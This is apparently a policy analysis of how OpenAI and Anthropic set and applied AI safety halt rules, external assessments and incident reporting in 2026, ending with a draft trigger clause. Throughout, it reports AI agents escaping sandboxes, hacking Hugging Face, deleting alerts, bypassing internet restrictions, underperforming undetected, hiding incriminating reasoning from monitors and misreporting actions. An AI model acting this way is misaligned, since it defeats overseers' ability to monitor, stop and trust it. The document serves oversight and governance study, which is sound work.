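Apollo plans to publish one report on whether training encouraged subversion and another on its other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but again it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

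An additional restriction applies to what Apollo learns in conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that an important monitor had been switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to discuss such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. This right reduces the danger that a heavily restricted review will look like an endorsement. If Apollo reported that it could not assess one of its four claims because OpenAI refused the necessary access, readers would know not to treat that claim as established, but they would still not know about the monitor.

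### The dispute over access

Critics said these terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

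This could deter the people an assessor most needs to hear from. An approved researcher can explain how a safeguard is supposed to work, but an engineer who is not on the list may know that it often fails. Von Arx argued that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. Ordinary messages between colleagues can also do this, since the people writing them are not preparing an answer for a reviewer.

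Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said the dismissals involved improper information sharing in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious about speaking to assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that colleagues had no good answer when asked why outside auditors were still negotiating over access that Altman had publicly promised.

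OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models where they mattered most for testing important safety claims. This defence has some merit, because an assessor does not need every Slack message to examine one training run, and unrestricted access would create security risks.

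But the defence works better for the narrow questions OpenAI chose than for a review of the company as a whole. As Mowshowitz notes, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors could finish all their assigned work without learning whether a model had met a trigger in the Preparedness Framework, or whether the required safeguards were in place. For those questions, Slack messages and unplanned conversations might be the best evidence.

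Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and keeping the final say over much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The article cites METR's October proposal, in which METR said outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

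The article also shows that complete access to a company's records is much less useful if reviewers don't have time to read them. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and eventually six. It had so much material to review that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although it considered their judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

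### What makes a review independent

Independent review requires freedom to speak as well as access to information. Anthropic's stress-testing team had all the information its colleagues had, but its members still worked for Anthropic. An outsider can speak freely but may know very little. An embedded assessor is meant to combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's freedom, so the terms of the assessor's engagement should protect both.

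The most important question about access is who decides what is relevant. An assessor limited to an agreed list of models and staff will have difficulty finding a problem the developer did not expect. The assessor should be able to follow evidence outside the original scope and get a prompt decision when the developer objects, ideally from someone who is not responsible for the model. OpenAI's protocols provide for changes of scope and for resolving disputes, and how these provisions are applied will be important evidence of how well the programme works.

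An assessor also needs to be free to publish unfavorable findings. A developer can reasonably ask for a short delay to fix a security flaw, or for the removal of details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to remove the conclusion. Where the evidence must stay secret, a second reviewer with full access could confirm that it supports what the assessor published. The parties should also disclose payments and other conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols cover such disclosures. They also cover cooling-off periods, which could discourage assessors from being lenient towards a future employer.

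Developers have been least willing to share power over the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans* describes how Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and how Google DeepMind sends response plans to its corporate councils. At OpenAI, the company's leaders make the final decision. The assessors OpenAI admitted in November investigate and report, but the company still decides what to do with their findings.

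Giving assessors a veto may not be the best solution. A small nonprofit that could block the release of a product worth billions would come under heavy pressure, and developers might choose assessors who were unlikely to use the veto. Assessors might also hesitate to raise doubts that were worth publishing but too weak to justify stopping a model.

A framework could instead attach a fixed consequence to the assessor's findings. For example, a model could stay in its sandbox until an outside assessor had confirmed each essential claim in its safety case. If the developer refused the assessor access, the affected claims would count as unconfirmed. The developer could still overrule the assessor, but only by publishing its reasons and the assessor's objection before it gave the model wider access. Outsiders could then see that the developer had gone ahead without the evidence its own rule required.

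## What has to happen once a trigger is met

A promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate does not settle which activities must stop, who can give the order, or what would justify starting again. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on their models in 2026, and they made many of these decisions during the events.

### The parts of a response plan

A developer can settle most of them in advance. A response plan should cover:

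- which activities stop at once, such as training, testing, internal use or release
- who can order the stop
- how quickly it must happen
- what evidence the developer needs before it resumes
- whom it tells, and when
- what happens if the evidence never arrives

Stopping a training run should be easier than restarting it. If an engineer on duty halts a run by mistake, the company loses some computing time and can resume the run later. Restarting a dangerous run could do far more damage, so restarting should require more people and better evidence.

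The deadline has to cover the whole process, from detecting a problem to stopping the model. Under its August 2026 monitoring rule, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that the most serious alerts are false. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. If each step took the full time allowed, the model would stop about 61 minutes after the monitors first detected a problem. Almost all of that time is spent raising the alert and deciding what to do, so a faster switch would barely help. A model that could do serious harm in ten minutes would need an automatic stop, which staff could lift if the alarm proved false.

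Work should stay paused by default. This gives the company a reason to investigate quickly, but also a reason to accept weak evidence when the delay becomes expensive.

### OpenAI's halt rule

If a model is Critical in any of the three categories that OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks, the company must by default halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". The framework sets no time limit, so the halt could in principle last forever.

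The rule only requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards, so read literally, it would let the company resume development once it had written an adequate plan, before building any of it. Another part of the framework would rule this out, because it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The framework also doesn't define the Critical standard. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards against a misaligned model and lists security controls, but only for the High level. OpenAI evidently regarded this as unfinished, since it wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

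When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra, it paused internal activities involving the model that did not meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the requirements, but OpenAI said that a significant number of workloads were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

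"Halt further development" most naturally means stopping all training of the model, so OpenAI's partial pause looks narrower than its rule. The company has two reasonable defences. First, it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and for models that are only forecast to reach that level, the framework requires additional safeguards but does not explicitly require a halt. Second, OpenAI could argue that it had already specified adequate safeguards when it announced the pause, so any required halt would have ended immediately.

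Both defences fit the text, so one reader could conclude that OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August, and another that it never had to stop. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards in place, as the framework required. The written rule instead requires OpenAI to halt development, but only until it has specified the safeguards. OpenAI's conduct was closer to Axios' description, because it kept individual workloads paused until they complied.

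OpenAI also held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. By then it must have considered its safeguards adequate for continued development, but it had not published a standard that anyone could use to check this.

### The standard for releasing Astra

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under its framework. It began releasing the model two days later, first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

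This is the framework's general standard, which also applies to High models before deployment. A Critical model presumably needs stronger safeguards to meet it, but OpenAI never amended the framework to explain how much stronger. OpenAI came closest to setting a Critical standard in the announcement, where it wrote that it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. To prevent unauthorised actions, it required "a very high standard for alignment" and, as a second layer, safeguards that could rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions.

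The system card OpenAI published with the model on 3 September adds some detail about internal use. The company encrypted saved versions of Astra, monitored all its tool use, and made it pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It also restricted the model's use for an initial period before making it more widely available as a coding agent. These are sensible measures, but a system card describes what a company did for one model, so OpenAI could choose different measures for its next Critical model without amending its framework.

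The evidence on alignment was mostly encouraging. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was also flagged about half as often as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

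But the second layer had become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

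This also makes the fall in flags harder to interpret. If the flags depend partly on what the model writes in its reasoning, weaker detection could explain some of the fall. For example, if monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. The Hugging Face test is less vulnerable to this problem because it records whether the model tried to reach a forbidden target.

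OpenAI may have been right that the improvement in alignment outweighed the loss of monitorability. But its framework sets no minimum for either, so outsiders cannot tell how much further monitorability would have had to fall for OpenAI to delay the release.

### Pauses in response to misbehaviour

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It had to extend the monitoring because, as Constantin reports, it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's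 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The framework did not clearly require any of these measures. When OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working, the framework requires only a review. Astra's possible Critical rating was a second reason for slowing down in August, so some of the measures had a basis in the written rules. But OpenAI's management appears to have decided most of the details as it went along.

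The next pause followed an incident on Sunday 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run did not stop automatically, and people were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this was one of OpenAI's highest-priority alerts, staff took five times as long as the August rule allowed.

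The questions seem to have done little damage. But OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions behind that case, which was a good reason to stop other runs that relied on the same restrictions. OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had already penalised the behaviour.

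OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had fixed the gap and to carry out further red-teaming before resuming the other work. The red-teaming condition did not specify a result, so OpenAI could have met it even if the tests showed that its defences were still poor. The tests did find serious weaknesses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws.

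OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October. It reported that its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. This claim is fairly modest, because a persistent agent might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. Press reports put the pause at 11 days, counting from the day of the incident. According to OpenAI's report, however, the company decided on the wider pause later, so some work may have stopped for less time.

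OpenAI made a different kind of decision in late September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to train later models from the same base. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

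OpenAI had no written trigger for this kind of deterioration, but it held the model back as if it had one. It is unclear how firmly it would do so again. Altman described the decision as "normal course", since the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI instead cited it as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. If it was mainly a product decision, OpenAI might not hold back a model that was equally misaligned but more useful.

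Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that Anthropic also discovered its models had breached real systems during evaluations. At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic later postponed pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic capabilities, for its next flagship model from November to January. This time, the company wanted to improve alignment and security before it began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company would wait longer if not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continued.

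The table compares these decisions, including OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra.

| Decision | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming | Basis in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra, 7 August | Critical cyber capability could not be ruled out | Internal work that did not meet new security requirements | Varied; much of it still paused on 18 August | Each workload meets the requirements | Partly required, depending on the reading |
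| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, summer | Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | Latest models intended for deployment, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Stronger environments and monitoring; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Mostly improvised |
| OpenAI, September | Agent gained internet access during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Reported as 11 days; permanent for the model involved | Gap fixed and further red-teaming done | Improvised |
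| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorised action than its predecessor | Release of one model | Permanent, though the base model could be reused | None | Improvised |
| Anthropic, July and August | Models breached outside systems during evaluations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | None set by the framework | Improvised |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident; higher standards for the next model | Pretraining of the next flagship | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Improvised |

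Most of these pauses went further than the companies' frameworks clearly required, which is a point in favour of letting managers decide. But the pauses came during intense public scrutiny. Outsiders also mostly hear about the cases where a company acted, so they cannot tell how often managers considered a pause after an incident and decided against it.

An improvised pause is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides alone when the work is good enough. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. An easy improvement would be for a developer to give an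 auditor its training schedule in advance, so that the auditor could confirm both the delay and the restart.

Improvisation can at least lead to better rules. OpenAI paused training in response to the September incident without a rule that called for it. About a week later, the company published guidelines for safety cases in training that called for a plan to pause affected runs.

### Who decides

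Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision if necessary.

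The advisory group is not very independent of the people it advises. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and chair, and can choose not to renew the members' one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. A member who repeatedly recommended delays could lose the position within a year without anyone having to give a reason.

The board committee is the main check within the company. OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it the power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. The value of this power depends on the committee hearing about a problem in time. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical only two days before it began the release. The committee may well have known much earlier, but if it first learned of the rating from that announcement,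 it had little chance to examine the evidence.

Control over releases is also not enough for a misaligned model, since the September incident happened during training. The framework has a fast track for urgent risks, in which the advisory group can process a report quickly and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the leadership. But this still depends on senior people considering a report, which would be far too slow for an agent that was already on the internet.

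OpenAI's August rule works better in emergencies because the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity themselves. The confusion in September suggests that each person on duty also needs to know that they can stop a run without the others' agreement. Leadership could still decide when to restart the run.

### Exceptions for competition

The framework's exception for competition lets OpenAI lower its safeguards once it has confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical model, released or not, without comparable safeguards. The overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI must remain more careful than the rival.

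The exception makes some sense for misuse, because terrorists who can already get dangerous advice from one company's model gain much less from a second model that gives the same advice. It makes little sense for misalignment, because each misaligned model is a separate source of danger.

Suppose a rival's model has a 1% chance of autonomously causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI's has a 0.1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is about 1.1%. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until its own model had a 0.9% chance, it would still be more careful than its rival, but the combined risk would rise to about 1.9%. That is surely a meaningful increase, so OpenAI could not use the exception if it applied its own conditions honestly. It would be simpler to state that the exception does not cover safeguards against misalignment.

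OpenAI would also have trouble confirming what a rival was doing, because outsiders can test a released model's refusals but mostly can't see the safeguards for training and internal use. OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on this exception.

### The right to amend

A developer can also avoid a rule by changing it. OpenAI calls its framework a living document and reviews it at least once a year. The advisory group recommends changes, and the leaders who would have to halt a model decide whether to adopt them, through the same process they use for other decisions.

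OpenAI needs some right to amend its framework, because the Critical standard was missing and only an amendment could add it. But the framework has no waiting period for changes that weaken it. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. This makes it harder to change a rule quietly, but a company can still make the change first and explain it afterwards. A developer could commit to waiting several months before any weaker rule takes effect, with no delay for stricter ones.

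### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic used its right to amend and removed its commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Karnofsky acknowledged that the old commitment had also pressured the company to find that its models had not crossed a threshold.

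The argument about competitors is reasonable for a long halt. A company that stopped for two years would probably lose its best staff and most of its influence over how others build AI. But the condition could make the pledge almost worthless, because when competition is fiercest, a company is most tempted to cut corners and least likely to have a comfortable lead. Tech Trenches made a similar objection to a later Anthropic proposal, in June, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The author thought at least one rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to slow down.

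Later events weaken Anthropic's case somewhat. Both companies paused important work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals, and both remained leading developers. Because these pauses lasted days or weeks, they show that a company can withstand a short halt, but not that it could survive an indefinite one. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional duty to pause for a few weeks and made only longer pauses depend on its competitors. Such a pause would give the company time to fix a problem like the one in September, or to show regulators and rivals why it thought everyone should stop.

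Amodei argued in November that voluntary measures were insufficient and proposed federal rules that would let a regulator ban the release of models that were too dangerous. Such rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage within the United States, although foreign developers might not face them.

### Reporting deadlines

SB 53 already requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours.

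The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the September incident did not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the agent's questions to a chatbot did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI still published an account within about a week.

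The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring could report much later than a careful one without missing the deadline. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not know it had lost control of its models until the victim told it.

Other companies may need to know before the state does, so they can protect their systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents* reports that Altman promised to be as transparent as possible, but said that organisations whose vulnerabilities the agents had found should decide whether to disclose them.

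SB 53's incident deadlines do not cover the decision to resume work. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

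## An example clause, tested on three events of 2026

The example clause below combines the parts of a complete rule. It does not come from any company's framework.

> 1. A model triggers this clause if:
>    - its 50% time horizon on METR's task suite is at least 8 hours; or
>    - it commits a serious act, which means entering or trying to enter a system, or evading or disabling monitoring, when its task does not allow this. One act is enough, even if it does no damage.
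> 2. A model meets a trigger unless the evidence rules this out. To rule out the first trigger, the whole 95% confidence interval for the time horizon must be below 8 hours.
> 3. The clause covers training, evaluation, internal use and release.
> 4. If the model meets the first trigger, the developer must stop all these uses within 24 hours, unless it has already satisfied paragraph 5. If the developer detects a serious act, it must stop them within one hour. It must also stop any other run that relies on a safeguard the act defeated. If nobody decides in time, the stop is automatic. Safety tests may continue under live monitoring if the outside reviewer agrees.
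> 5. Use may resume once the head of safety and an outside reviewer, appointed in advance, each consider both of these claims at least 95% likely:
>    - the model cannot gain access that nobody gave it;
>    - staff would stop an attempt before it did damage outside the company.
>
>    Each claim needs at least two kinds of evidence that would not fail for the same reason.
> 6. A change that weakens this clause does not apply to a model already in training or under assessment.

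The 8-hour threshold is slightly stricter than the 9.4 hours in the earlier worked example, and it depends on the same assumed danger level.

A model can do damage outside only if both claims in paragraph 5 are false, meaning that it gains access and staff fail to stop it. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.25%. If a single mistake would make both false, that chance is 5%.

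Paragraph 6 is there because companies tend to revise their rules when a model is about to test them. On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained how it interpreted its cybersecurity rule. Constantin reports that in August the company was rewriting its whole framework while Astra was still being assessed. Under paragraph 6, a stricter rule could still apply immediately.

A clause drafted now should do fairly well on the events of 2026, because its drafter knows how they turned out. The events are more useful for finding where people could still disagree about what the clause requires.

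### GPT-5.3-Codex

If GPT-5.3-Codex met the capability trigger, OpenAI would have had to support both claims before its staff could use the model, well before the release on 5 February. It probably could not have. OpenAI had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months, but only after the fact, and the system covered internal use of Codex only on standard scaffolds. This monitoring provides some evidence about how the model behaved, but it does not show that staff would have stopped an attempt in time.

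Outsiders cannot tell from public information whether the model met the trigger, because OpenAI's system card gives no time horizon for the model. Under paragraph 2, the trigger would have counted as met if OpenAI had no reliable estimate of the time horizon. If OpenAI did have one, outsiders would need to see it to check.

A rough extrapolation suggests that a model released in February would have been close to the trigger. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released about two and a half months earlier, had an upper end of 5.8 hours. The upper end for the February model would be about 9 hours if horizons double every four months, which meets the trigger, but only about 7.5 hours if they double every seven months, which does not.

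Whether the behaviour trigger applies is also arguable. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, the model set off too many alerts to complete the task, so it used a flaw in the test setup to delete them. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar things without success. Deleting alerts would normally be serious under the clause, but the task was to get past the defences of a simulated network. Evading detection was therefore part of the task, even though OpenAI had not intended this route. The phrase "beyond what its task allows" does not settle whether the model's behaviour counts, so someone would have to decide.

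OpenAI's explanation of what it had meant by "in conjunction with" would have made no difference, because under paragraph 6 a narrower reading published on release day could have applied only to later models.

### The Hugging Face attack

The clause would have required OpenAI to stop the agents in late May, about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had several later opportunities to act, which it describes in its technical report on the incident and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

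| Date | What staff had found | What OpenAI did | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others without authorisation, and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board | A halt within one hour |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, traced to agents in a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | A halt within one hour |
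| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed evaluations on 7 July | A halt until both claims had enough support and the outside reviewer agreed |
| 19 July | Further suspicious activity, after the attack on Hugging Face was over | Began stopping the evaluation runs | The runs should already have stopped |

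The clause would have made the clearest difference to the decision on 27 June. The on-call staff judged that the activity was not bad enough to justify interrupting an evaluation. Under the clause, they would have had to stop the run unless they could show within an hour that the agents had not tried to enter any system beyond their task. They would not have needed to understand everything the agents were doing, or to know what another team had seen in May.

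The capability trigger would also have applied. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours for its time horizon under standard scoring, so nobody could rule out a horizon of 8 hours. OpenAI said the unreleased model that led the attack was comparable in scale to Sol. That model would have counted as over the threshold until a test showed otherwise. OpenAI could then have continued its cyber evaluations only under live monitoring and with an outside reviewer's agreement.

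That exception for safety tests is risky, because the attack began in a safety test that OpenAI believed was isolated. Without the exception, though, a developer could not collect the evidence it needed to resume.

It is unclear whether a halt would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's summary leaves out which model its staff observed in May, although paragraph 4 would also have stopped other runs that relied on the same restrictions. The agents found a new way onto the internet on 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed and just after OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about. A reviewer might have missed that route too. The account of May and June is also largely OpenAI's own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July.

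Both protections the clause relies on failed in July, partly because OpenAI had underestimated the model. As a result, it did not monitor the model, and it designed the test environment around the threat as it then understood it. This is closer to the 5% case above than to the 0.25% case. A reviewer should therefore ask whether each claim would still hold if the model were much more capable than its developer thought.

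OpenAI's new monitoring might have given it enough time. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded activity with the new system running. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A one-hour deadline would have left more than 29 hours to spare. The replay may overstate how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely and knew what its monitors needed to catch.

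The investigation also revealed a gap in the clause. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and increasingly communicated without permission. A trigger based on a rising rate of such lesser misconduct might have applied before any single act was clearly serious, if someone had been measuring the rate at the time.

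### The 20 September incident

The clause would have required OpenAI to stop the training run within an hour of the alert, along with every other run that relied on the same network restrictions. Because the agent had left its authorised environment, the requirement would have applied even though the agent's questions to an outside chatbot did little damage.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. But nobody stopped the run until about two and a half hours after that person acknowledged the alert. The clause would have ended the run roughly an hour and a half sooner, and the automatic stop would have removed the confusion about whether to end it.

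OpenAI has since shown that such a stop is practical. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. If the Control Room fails, models in those jobs cannot produce further output. A monitoring model can also order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

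It is less certain whether OpenAI could have resumed on 1 October under the clause. Its red-teaming was one kind of evidence for the first claim, but a reviewer would have had to decide whether finding no easy, undetected route to the internet justified 95% confidence in either claim. The published accounts describe OpenAI's own tests but no outside approval before the restart, and the company did not announce its agreements with outside assessors until mid-November. If OpenAI had not appointed a reviewer in advance, the halt would probably have lasted longer than 11 days.

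OpenAI was stricter than the clause in deciding never to resume training the model involved. The clause would have allowed training to resume once both claims had enough support. A developer might reasonably add a rule that a model which commits a serious act during training cannot be released, since further training could teach it to hide the behaviour.

### Weak points

The 8-hour threshold is already too low to tell leading models apart. METR's standard estimate for Sol was above it in June, and newer models are probably well beyond it. If horizons double every four months, a company whose best model has an 8-hour horizon will have one with a 64-hour horizon a year later. The first trigger would then apply to every new leading model, so the clause would need a second, higher threshold with stricter conditions. The clause should also require the developer to review both thresholds every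 few months, and to raise one only on evidence that the danger starts at a longer horizon than it had thought, not just because its models have passed the threshold.

The measure may also stop working, because models become too capable for it or METR revises it. A revision could move a model across the threshold without any change in the model, so a real clause would have to specify the suite's version and scoring method. Under paragraph 2, an unusable result counts against the model, but a developer that could never produce a usable one would have no reason to keep testing.

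The behaviour trigger would cause many false alarms. In February, OpenAI used deliberately difficult examples to test a monitor for dangerous cyber content. The monitor caught 88.8% of the dangerous responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were dangerous, which is about three false alarms for every correct one. It was built to catch misuse, and a monitor for serious acts by a model might do better or worse. Staff would have an hour to dismiss each alert, and under the doubt rule, any alert they could not dismiss in time would halt the model.

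People will also disagree about what is serious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that had got around its restrictions, then replayed some of the earlier cases with new safeguards in place. OpenAI rated all the misconduct that the safeguards missed as low severity. In one case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, but failed. The example clause would require a complete halt if the same thing happened in real use. OpenAI's rating is understandable because the attempt failed, but the behaviour is close to what the clause is meant to catch. A reasonable compromise would be to restrict the model's access after a failed attempt on an internal system, and to keep the full halt for successful attempts, attempts on outside systems and interference with monitoring.

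OpenAI later adjusted its safeguards for that model to interrupt people less often. Some such tuning is necessary, but because a serious alert can lead to a halt, the outside reviewer should check after each change what the monitors miss.

Finally, the clause would put a developer that adopted it alone at a disadvantage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost of its new monitoring directly on to customers, and predicts thinner margins and longer release cycles as a result. The halts could set the developer back further, and the clause sets no limit on how long they can last. If horizons double every four months, the horizon of a rival's best model would grow by about 19% during a one-month halt, and the clause would do nothing to make the rival's models safer.

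The clause's one-hour stop and its ban on weakening the rules for a model under assessment impose little burden when nothing has gone wrong, so a developer could adopt them without waiting for anyone else. The open-ended halt and the outside reviewer's power to extend it are much harder for a developer to accept alone.
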